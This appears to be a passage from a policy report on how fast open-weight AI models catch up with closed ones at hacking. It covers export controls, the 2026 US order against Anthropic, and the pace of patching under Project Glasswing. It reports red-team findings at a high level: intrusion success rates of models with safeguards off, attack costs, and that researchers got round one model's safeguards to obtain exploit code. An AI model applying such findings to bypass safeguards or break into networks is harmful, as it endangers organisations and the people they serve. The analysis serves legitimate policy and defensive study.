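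On the other test, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. The average understates the danger because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

The two institutes didn't convert these scores into months, but they showed that the best open-weight model in July still couldn't do what had made Mythos Preview alarming in April.

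### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later, Moonshot released a much stronger version. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a model that has already learned from a huge body of text by having it practice particular kinds of task.

Moonshot also removed cyberattack material from training to limit misuse. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found the launch announcement unusually frank about how Moonshot had measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, but noted that outsiders couldn't check the company's figures until it published the weights.

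Removing lessons on hacking from a model's training data doesn't necessarily remove the skill, because hacking draws on ordinary programming. Mythos Preview became good at exploits without specific training. A developer that wants to sell a coding assistant can't easily leave out material on how computers work.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in early November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Mythos 5 isn't Anthropic's most capable model, but AISI treats it as representative of the best closed models of June. Both models attacked three new simulated networks, with the same tools and no internet connection. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off and Kimi K3.1 Pro as released. Faisal (2026) gives the details in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude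 Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

| Network | What the model faced | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | It began inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine and weaker login methods disabled | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | It began outside with no password, facing patched machines and one vulnerable website | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
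| Zero Energy | The network had no planted way in and no known weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The models were closer than the success counts suggest. On the 23-step Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19. On the advanced version, Mythos 5's best attempt reached step 21. With so few attempts, one extra success is very weak evidence of which model is better, and AISI says only that they are comparable.

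Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5 (Martin 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If those cost about as much as successful ones, a break-in would cost around $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version, which is still trivial for a ransomware gang.

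Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks, so AISI had no safeguards to defeat. But AISI didn't test how well the model develops exploits, the ability Moonshot had tried to reduce. Moonshot's attempt may have made the model worse at developing exploits while leaving it able to move through a network using existing weaknesses.

Moonshot released the model about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and the weights followed nearly two weeks later. In July, AISI was unsure whether open models would repeat the spring's unusually large jump, but they did, and it took them about as long as before.

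No security staff watched any of the networks, no automated system responded to the intrusion, and a model lost nothing by setting off alarms. Both versions of Doing Life also had a route to the goal deliberately built in. At a real company, someone might well notice an intruder before the twentieth step. The tests are therefore a poor guide to how many real companies such a model could break into. These limitations matter less for measuring the lag between open and closed models, since both faced the same conditions.

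### What only closed models can do

AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two closed OpenAI models broke in by routes nobody had planned. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models tested ideas and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had never seen on its ranges. The fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. These models, too, ran with their safeguards off, so the public would not get the same results from them.

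The gap in what models can do can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same. At the end of 2026, an open-weight model never broke into this network, while the models it lagged behind did so every time. If the lag holds, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. The National Cyber Security Centre also expects one in 2027.

The lag also protects people only to the extent that the closed model's safeguards work, because criminals who can get the same help from a closed model don't have to wait for an open one. Fasano and colleagues report that simple tricks that usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the test covered only simple tricks.

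### Why the same capability gets cheaper

In the 2023 paper *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why a capability doesn't stay exclusive. The price of computing power falls as chips improve, and better algorithms need less computing power to reach the same result. Together, these trends lower the cost of training a model to any fixed level of capability.

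As a given AI capability gets cheaper, more people can afford it, which is called the access effect. The performance effect is that everyone gets more for the same money, including the richest developers, who can therefore stay ahead and will usually discover new dangers first.

Suppose a model with a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train, and the cost halves every year. After three years the cost is $12.5 million, which is still too much for a group with $10 million. After four years it is $6.25 million, and the group can afford it. By then, a company that still spends $100 million gets a training run that would have cost $1.6 billion at the start. The group can now train a model with the old capability, but it is as far behind the company as it was at the start.

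The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how much open weights can shorten the lag. The group waits four years because it has to train the model itself. If a well-funded company trains an equivalent after five months and publishes the weights, the group pays nothing for training and waits only five months. The lag then depends on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish, rather than on the attackers' budget.

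Developers can also catch up without training a new base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training" in GLM-5.3, which shares its base model with GLM-5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro likewise reuses Kimi K3. In each case, a company made an existing model much better at hacking within about three months. Since the older weights are public, another organisation with enough chips and expertise could in principle try the same.

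Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This saves much of the work of discovering what good answers look like. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. It also suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking, since Moonshot may have trained it mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects. If so, a closed model that refuses hacking requests would slow its imitators as well as its users. But this explanation is a hypothesis that assumes the accusation is true, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's rapid improvement suggests that any such weakness was short-lived.

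Using a capability also gets cheaper over time. On short tasks that both models always solved, AISI spent $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, which came out four months later. A full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. Costs fall among closed models as well. The median successful attack on Zero Energy cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra.

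Toner's rule of thumb was that AI capabilities take a couple of years to get from a world-class computing cluster to a laptop. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card reach the level of the best models within a year. But the strongest open-weight models can be much too large for a home computer. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most people would have to rent powerful machines or use an online service, whose operator could in principle notice what they were doing. A capability can therefore be free to download some time before an amateur can run it in private.

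### Biology

There seems to be no comparable published estimate of the lag for biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, but this is a finding about the model's safeguards and doesn't show how much its answers would help someone make a weapon.

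Biological capabilities are harder to measure because researchers can't safely let a novice make a pathogen to see whether a model helps. They have to rely on written questions or on trials in which people attempt harmless laboratory work with and without a model. These trials are slow, and repeating one for every new open-weight release would be expensive.

The starting date is also unclear, because in May 2025 Anthropic said only that it couldn't rule out Claude Opus 4 giving serious help with weapons. If open models trailed it by three or four months, the general lag Epoch AI reports, they reached its overall level before the end of 2025. Whether they also matched it in biology is unknown, and the table above gives little reason to assume that models that catch up in one skill also catch up in another.

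### What the lags imply for the four positions

These figures weaken the case for denying access but do not settle it, because they come from a period when capable developers are free to publish their weights. If all of them stopped, terrorists would have to steal a model or wait until they could train one, which might take years. But denying access would depend on the cooperation of a handful of companies, mostly Chinese, that now choose to publish. Moonshot's removal of training material shows that such a company may accept some restraint, and that much of the capability can remain afterward.

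Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions gain a few months at most, which looks about right for hacking under current practice. Many of the defences they favour, such as dividing up hospital networks, may take longer than seven months. In that case, operators would have to start before the danger appears in a closed model or accept being exposed for a time.

The same problem limits Toner's plan. If the adaptation buffer begins only when a closed model demonstrates a capability, defenders have four to seven months, which is enough time to repair some widely used software but not to re-equip thousands of water utilities. A fairly steady lag still helps them plan, because they can expect everyone to have a new closed model's capabilities in about half a year. Because the lag shrank after 2025, they would be wise to plan for four months instead of seven.

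The lag between the leading models and open-weight ones matters least to people who fear losing control of the most advanced systems, since GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a hardened network before any open-weight model could. The lag does affect how much would be lost by slowing down, which depends on whether followers such as Moonshot make their own progress or copy the leader. Outsiders can't yet tell which they mostly do.

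## What controls on access can achieve and what they cost

Open-weight models have trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months while developers were free to publish their weights. Governments could prohibit publication, but so far they have mostly relied on export controls, which restrict what crosses a border or reaches a foreigner and usually exempt anything already public. These controls therefore restrict companies that keep their models private more than companies that publish their weights.

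| Control | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Main way round it | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | Sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Chip companies and their foreign customers, above all in China | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, making chips at home | Chinese developers, and American companies that lose sales |
| US order of June 2026 | Foreigners' access to two Anthropic models | One company | Using another company's model | Users of the two models, including defenders in allied countries |
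| China's draft export controls | Exports of 23 AI technologies | Chinese companies | Publishing the technology | Chinese companies that sell it abroad |
| A licence for open-weight releases | Publication of dangerous weights | Developers in the country that requires the licence | Downloading weights from another country | Researchers and small companies that rely on open models |
| US encryption controls of the 1990s | Exports of strong encryption | American software companies | Publishing the code, or buying a foreign product | American exporters, and foreign users with weaker security |

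### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them. The US government has since approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, which is better than the Chinese chips available to Chinese developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that the Chinese government then discouraged its developers from buying the H200, to get them to buy Chinese chips instead. Part of China's shortage therefore now results from its own government's policy, and lifting the American controls might ease it less than one would expect.

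Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls have failed. They argue that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening, and that the pressure drove China to build a cheaper supply chain of its own. They cite data from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. But traffic partly reflects price, since a customer may choose a cheap model without thinking it the best. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap between Chinese and American models also grew slightly after October 2025.

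Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if their developers had unlimited chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests that the controls have an effect. Still, other Chinese companies went on to build Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The controls probably make frontier training more expensive and somewhat slower, but they haven't prevented it.

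A developer that can't buy chips may be able to rent them in another country. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department has consistently held that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, but the bill was still pending in Congress at the end of June.

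Someone who only runs a finished model needs so few chips that these controls hardly matter. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes of memory at four bits each. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so two ordinary servers with eight chips each could hold the whole model with room to spare. A policy that kept 90% of the world's advanced chips away from a country could severely limit its largest training runs and still leave it enough chips to run thousands of copies of the model.

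The International Center for Law and Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* concludes that governments should worry less about hardware and more about the places where people use AI, such as cloud services with identity checks and monitoring. That would help against customers of those services, but not against a criminal who runs AI on two private servers and so never goes through the checks.

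### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own employees, from using either one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

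Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reports that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

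Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test on the other models. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly didn't intend to control other models with comparable hacking skills. If Anthropic is right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could already get elsewhere.

#### The legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that lets the department require an export licence immediately, without publishing a rule and inviting comments. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

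Mayer Brown reports that this letter relied on two authorities. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated remote use of a model as an export. It had also never used these authorities to require a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons.

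Export law fits model weights best, because someone could send them abroad. But Anthropic's weights never left its servers, so a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users. Rozenshtein points out that such a control would still have shut out some of the foreign engineers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute, doubt that the law suits AI at all, because it was designed for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties".

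A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order went beyond the government's powers. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned against assuming that the government would lose, since courts give it considerable leeway on national security.

#### What users and allies lost

The order forced Anthropic to recall a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Customers who relied on Fable 5 for their work had to switch to older models. Investors also had reason to worry, because the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling their best models worldwide, as Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) observed.

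Allied governments mostly lost defensive capability. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had negotiated access to Mythos 5 only days earlier, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) describes how the British government spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance". More than 100 security experts, led by Alex Stamos, urged Washington to lift the ban because it could weaken defenders.

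The order did limited damage to defence, because defenders lost the newest tool for a few weeks but could keep using the older one. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to Mythos Preview, and the company said that the order did not affect its other models. The order probably did more harm to defenders' confidence that they could rely on an American model in their plans.

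Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans shouldn't read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at them. He says it may have addressed a real security concern or overreacted to one. His reading fits the events, since the order also cut off Americans. But losing a security tool overnight puts a hospital at the same risk whether or not anyone meant to harm it.

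#### How the order ended

On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for certain American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June it lifted the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), he kept the option of reimposing the controls. Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

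The order produced a better filter. Anthropic says the new filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company had already set Fable 5's filters to refuse many requests that were probably innocent.

The order did very little to delay proliferation. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that no border could keep from its users. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release as a response to the ban, but Z.ai must have trained the model well beforehand, so the ban could have affected only the timing and the advertising. Even a permanent order would have lost much of its purpose by early November, when anyone could download the comparable Kimi K3.1 Pro.

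The order did change how American companies release models. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government testing before release. According to the think tank CEPA, the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before it came out. Ten days after the executive order, a company that had cooperated lost its product anyway, so HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary the process is. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal."

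The choice of target also raised suspicion. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk, which followed a dispute about using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to applying export controls selectively, with no published criteria, to a company the administration dislikes. This objection is serious even if officials acted in good faith, because outsiders could not check whether they had. Just Security adds that without broader safety rules, the department may have no tool except private letters of this kind. The episode therefore supports a law with published standards more than it supports leaving the government with no power to act.

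### Proposals to license or restrict releases

A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 was the closest the United States came to a general control on weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and officials thought fewer than five models in the world exceeded that threshold, according to *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal that May. The rule did not cover open weights, so a company could have avoided it by publishing its model's weights. A threshold based on training operations also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms can produce the same capabilities with fewer operations and developers can greatly improve an old base model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

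Amodei's proposed law would go further by letting an agency block a release, whether the weights were open or closed. The European Union already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks, test their models against attack and report serious incidents. It gained powers to enforce these duties in August 2026. Developers must therefore look for dangers before release, but they don't need a permit to release a model.

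China requires every AI service for the public to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it opens. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 large models registered by the end of 2025, and they cite this as proof that advance review and rapid progress can go together. The system's record is weaker evidence that review keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both came from companies that work under it.

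On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to install a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The American order cut off this second kind of access.

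The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, so it would not affect GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. It offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, and the effect on future models depends on how officials apply it. The lag will stay the same if they approve everything, but if they first examine a model's hacking capabilities, Beijing could hold back a release that no American law could stop. The ministry says that one aim is to prevent misuse, but also that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

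### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to stop useful software from leaving the country. For much of the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a weapon, and American companies could not easily export encryption products unless they used short keys, typically 40 bits long. Netscape offered Americans a browser with strong encryption and everyone else a version with weak encryption. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used spare time on his institute's computers to break a message encrypted by the weak version in about eight days.

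Strong encryption spread despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP reached the internet in 1991 and was soon in use abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. His supporters printed the source code as a book, because the controls didn't cover books, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

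The controls were still causing some harm 15 years after most of them ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old weak encryption, which programmers had never removed. This left Americans exposed, even though the controls had been meant for foreigners.

William Reinsch ran the Commerce Department's export controls during part of that period. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he lists encryption, night-vision equipment and communications satellites as cases where strict American controls encouraged buyers and rival countries to turn to alternatives. He also objects to loose controls, because they let American products reach China and Russia through careless sales or smuggling. He thinks there may be no right answer, and prefers to rely on staying ahead.

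The history of encryption controls is a good guide to what happens once an AI capability is public. PGP and GLM-5.3 are both files that anyone can copy, and an export rule that exempts publication gives people a reason to publish. The history is less useful for the period before a capability is public, because a few skilled programmers could write a strong encryption program from published research, while training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power. For some months, only a handful of companies may be able to build a model with a new capability, which is few enough for a government to regulate.

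Encryption also mostly protects the people who use it. Its spread made messages harder for police and spies to read, but made online banking and shopping much safer. A model that writes exploits helps both attackers and defenders, while most people would gain nothing from a model that helped a novice make a pathogen. The failure of the encryption controls is therefore a strong argument against restricting general-purpose models, but a much weaker one against withholding a few skills that hardly anyone needs.

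American intelligence agencies have since come to want the opposite restriction. On 8 December 2026, Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. Martin reports that this followed accounts of pressure from the National Security Agency, after AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. The limit covers one kind of task, whatever the customer's nationality. It still stops honest researchers from using Claude to check whether an encryption system is secure, and anyone with a capable open-weight model can still use that instead.

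### Liberty, power and releases that nobody can undo

A licence for open-weight releases would bind only developers in the country that required it. If the United States required one, Americans could still download a Chinese model. To prevent that, the government would have to act against the websites that host the weights, then the cloud companies that run them, and eventually people who keep a copy at home. Each step would affect more people who had done nothing wrong, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect extraordinary interventions to grow in this way. A government could stop after the first step or two and accept that determined people will get the weights. That would give the public less protection but leave most of their liberty intact, much as existing laws against pirated films do.

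Drafting a narrower law does less to answer the objection about power. Whoever decides which models are too dangerous also decides who may have the most useful tool for defending a network. In June one cabinet secretary made that decision in a private letter, and for a time only people approved by the government and one company had access. A rule that ended open-weight releases would make everyone depend on such approval permanently.

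Supporters of restrictions reply that companies also exercise power over other people when they publish a model. If a company releases a model that can break into hospital computer systems, patients haven't agreed to the risk and can't avoid it by not downloading the model. The company can't take the model back, whereas a government can lift a restriction. The June order lasted 18 days, and any mistaken restrictions had largely ended by July.

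This reply is partly convincing, but refusing access can also put people at risk without their consent. Patients may suffer if a British defender misses a flaw because they lost access to Mythos 5. The balance depends on the capability. Restricting hacking skills burdens a great many defenders and protects people for only a few months, while restricting help with dangerous viruses burdens few people. A release that enabled one successful attack with such a virus could do far more harm than delaying some research by a year. The case for restricting publication is therefore much stronger in virology, provided that testers can show the model has the skill.

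Published criteria, a right of appeal, and an expiry date that forces officials to justify each renewal would reduce the danger of abuse in either case. These safeguards would not have slowed a well-founded order by much, since a law can let an agency act at once and hear from the company afterwards.

### What the United States and China could do together

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China and most of the strongest closed models come from the United States, so neither government can keep a capability from terrorists on its own. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings collection by American and Chinese scholars, Chan argues, as Hendrycks does, that both countries have an interest in stopping terrorists from misusing AI. He proposes that they agree on common rules for what models should refuse to do, share information about people who try to misuse models, and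 set up emergency hotlines.

Common rules would prevent what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which a terrorist looks for the country whose models have the weakest safeguards. The rules would work for closed services but fail for open-weight models unless they also covered what a company may publish, because users can remove the refusals from those models. Sharing information is easier to start, and the two countries have cooperated a little on terrorism and drug trafficking before. But each government would be tempted to withhold its most useful examples of successful misuse, because the other side can learn from them how to get the same result.

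The hotline that the White House took steps towards in September 2026 could help contain a crisis, but it would not stop criminals from getting a dangerous model. If a criminal group used one to attack an American power company and made the attack look Chinese, a quick call might keep the two governments from retaliating against each other. If officials also used the line between crises to discuss new dangers, as Chan suggests, it could give some warning before the next release.

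Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, would start with small steps, such as each country separately adopting safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. He wants cooperation to target specific dangerous uses and opposes broad limits on the spread of AI, partly because they would hold back poorer countries. That position leaves room for an agreement to withhold help with pathogens, but very little for one that would end open-weight releases. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, warns that even a narrow agreement would be hard to verify, because laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive footprint of nuclear plants. But a published model is much easier to check than a secret laboratory, because either government could download it and test whether it helps with a forbidden task.

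### Countries that depend on both

Most countries cannot stop an American or Chinese company from releasing a model, and since June they have also had reason to doubt that they can keep access to one. Allies such as the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea have a little leverage because they make equipment or components that the chip industry needs. The German Marshall Fund therefore thinks no export control on frontier AI will work without them. It proposes a coalition that would agree on controls and access together, because the older export-control groups decide by consensus and update their lists slowly. According to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, leaders at the G7 summit in June discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models for cybersecurity.

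Trusted status is only as reliable as the promise behind it. The order overrode ENISA's agreement with Anthropic when the agreement was only days old. A binding treaty or a guaranteed notice period would protect access better. An allied hospital network could use even 30 days' notice to move to another model.

Countries without that leverage have turned to open weights. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. Two days after the American order, the city of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, also based on Qwen. Such a model may be months behind the best closed ones, but no foreign government can switch it off. Limits on open-weight releases would therefore take away some attackers' tools, but also these countries' protection against being cut off. Qi adds that many developing countries lack the officials and police to deal with AI-enabled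 crime, so a small group can do disproportionate damage there. Technical help with defences may matter more to these countries than taking part in talks about which models to restrict.

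## Whether defenders use the time: software security and biosecurity

A delay protects people only if defences are ready before the delay ends. Software defenders had nearly five months in 2026, between the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Their work in that time is the best evidence yet on whether a delay leads to protection. Biosecurity has had no comparable test, and its main defences take longer to build.

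### Project Glasswing from April to November

Anthropic first gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners could use the credits to write fixes as well as to find flaws. But volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they most needed more people to read the reports and write the fixes. The donations, which might pay for such people, were much smaller than the credits.

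These volunteers already had more work than they could handle. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who said that AI-written security reports had been junk until about a month earlier and were now real. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on them. Willison, an independent developer with no access to the model, thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off, though he would have liked OpenAI to take part.

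Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found 10,000 or more flaws. In Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

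Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. The company gave three reasons: the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before publication had barely begun, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the whole system was overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only flaws already patched, and so leaves out the hardest cases and the most neglected projects.

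Two later counts show whether the maintainers caught up. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found 202 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list of reported flaws (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic (2026) published newer totals on its dashboard on 2 November, covering 680 projects.

| Date | Whose count | Flaws reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched |
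|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Anthropic, serious flaws only | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Around the start of September | Garrity, all flaws | About 2,500 | 202 | 8% |
| 2 November | Anthropic, all flaws | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The counts cover different sets of flaws, so the small changes in the last column mean little. Seven months after the launch, maintainers had patched roughly one in eight reported flaws, a share no higher than in May. Many of the November reports were recent, and Anthropic may not know about every repair, but reports kept arriving at least as fast as maintainers could deal with them.

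Companies that repaired their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. In May, Anthropic said that customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model that is weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview. Companies with paid programmers and control over their own releases could evidently do more with a weaker model than volunteers could with reports from a stronger one.

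On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. The company admitted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first group had included few organisations from power, water and healthcare. A water company that joined in June and immediately met the security requirements had about three months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, which about 200 organisations had after the expansion.

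On 6 October, Anthropic opened an expanded programme in which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access to its best models. By then, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for weeks. Most defenders therefore spent the head start outside the programme, relying on public models and the patches its members produced.

### What outsiders made of the project

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend in building exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages.

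It is less clear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, and Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, which other AI tools had already searched. Stenberg's team confirmed one of them, which was low severity.

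Bruce Schneier is harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, where he calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also objects that Anthropic withheld the details anyone would need to check its claims. Some secrecy is reasonable while a flaw remains unpatched, but this secrecy left outsiders dependent on the company's totals. Schneier's doubt about the model's advantage is fair for finding flaws but much weaker for exploiting them.

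The Insurance Journal analysis *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (May 2026) suggests a more modest benefit. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, said that Mythos scanned code much faster and helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. Since checking reports by hand was the slowest step, a model that reduces false alarms may help defenders more than one that only finds more flaws.

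According to Garrity's review, the model had produced 26,153 findings, of which under 10% had reached a maintainer. The 202 repairs therefore amounted to less than 1% of all findings but about 8% of those reported. The first percentage is low mostly because so many findings were still waiting to be checked, and the second because reported flaws were still waiting to be repaired. In 18 cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

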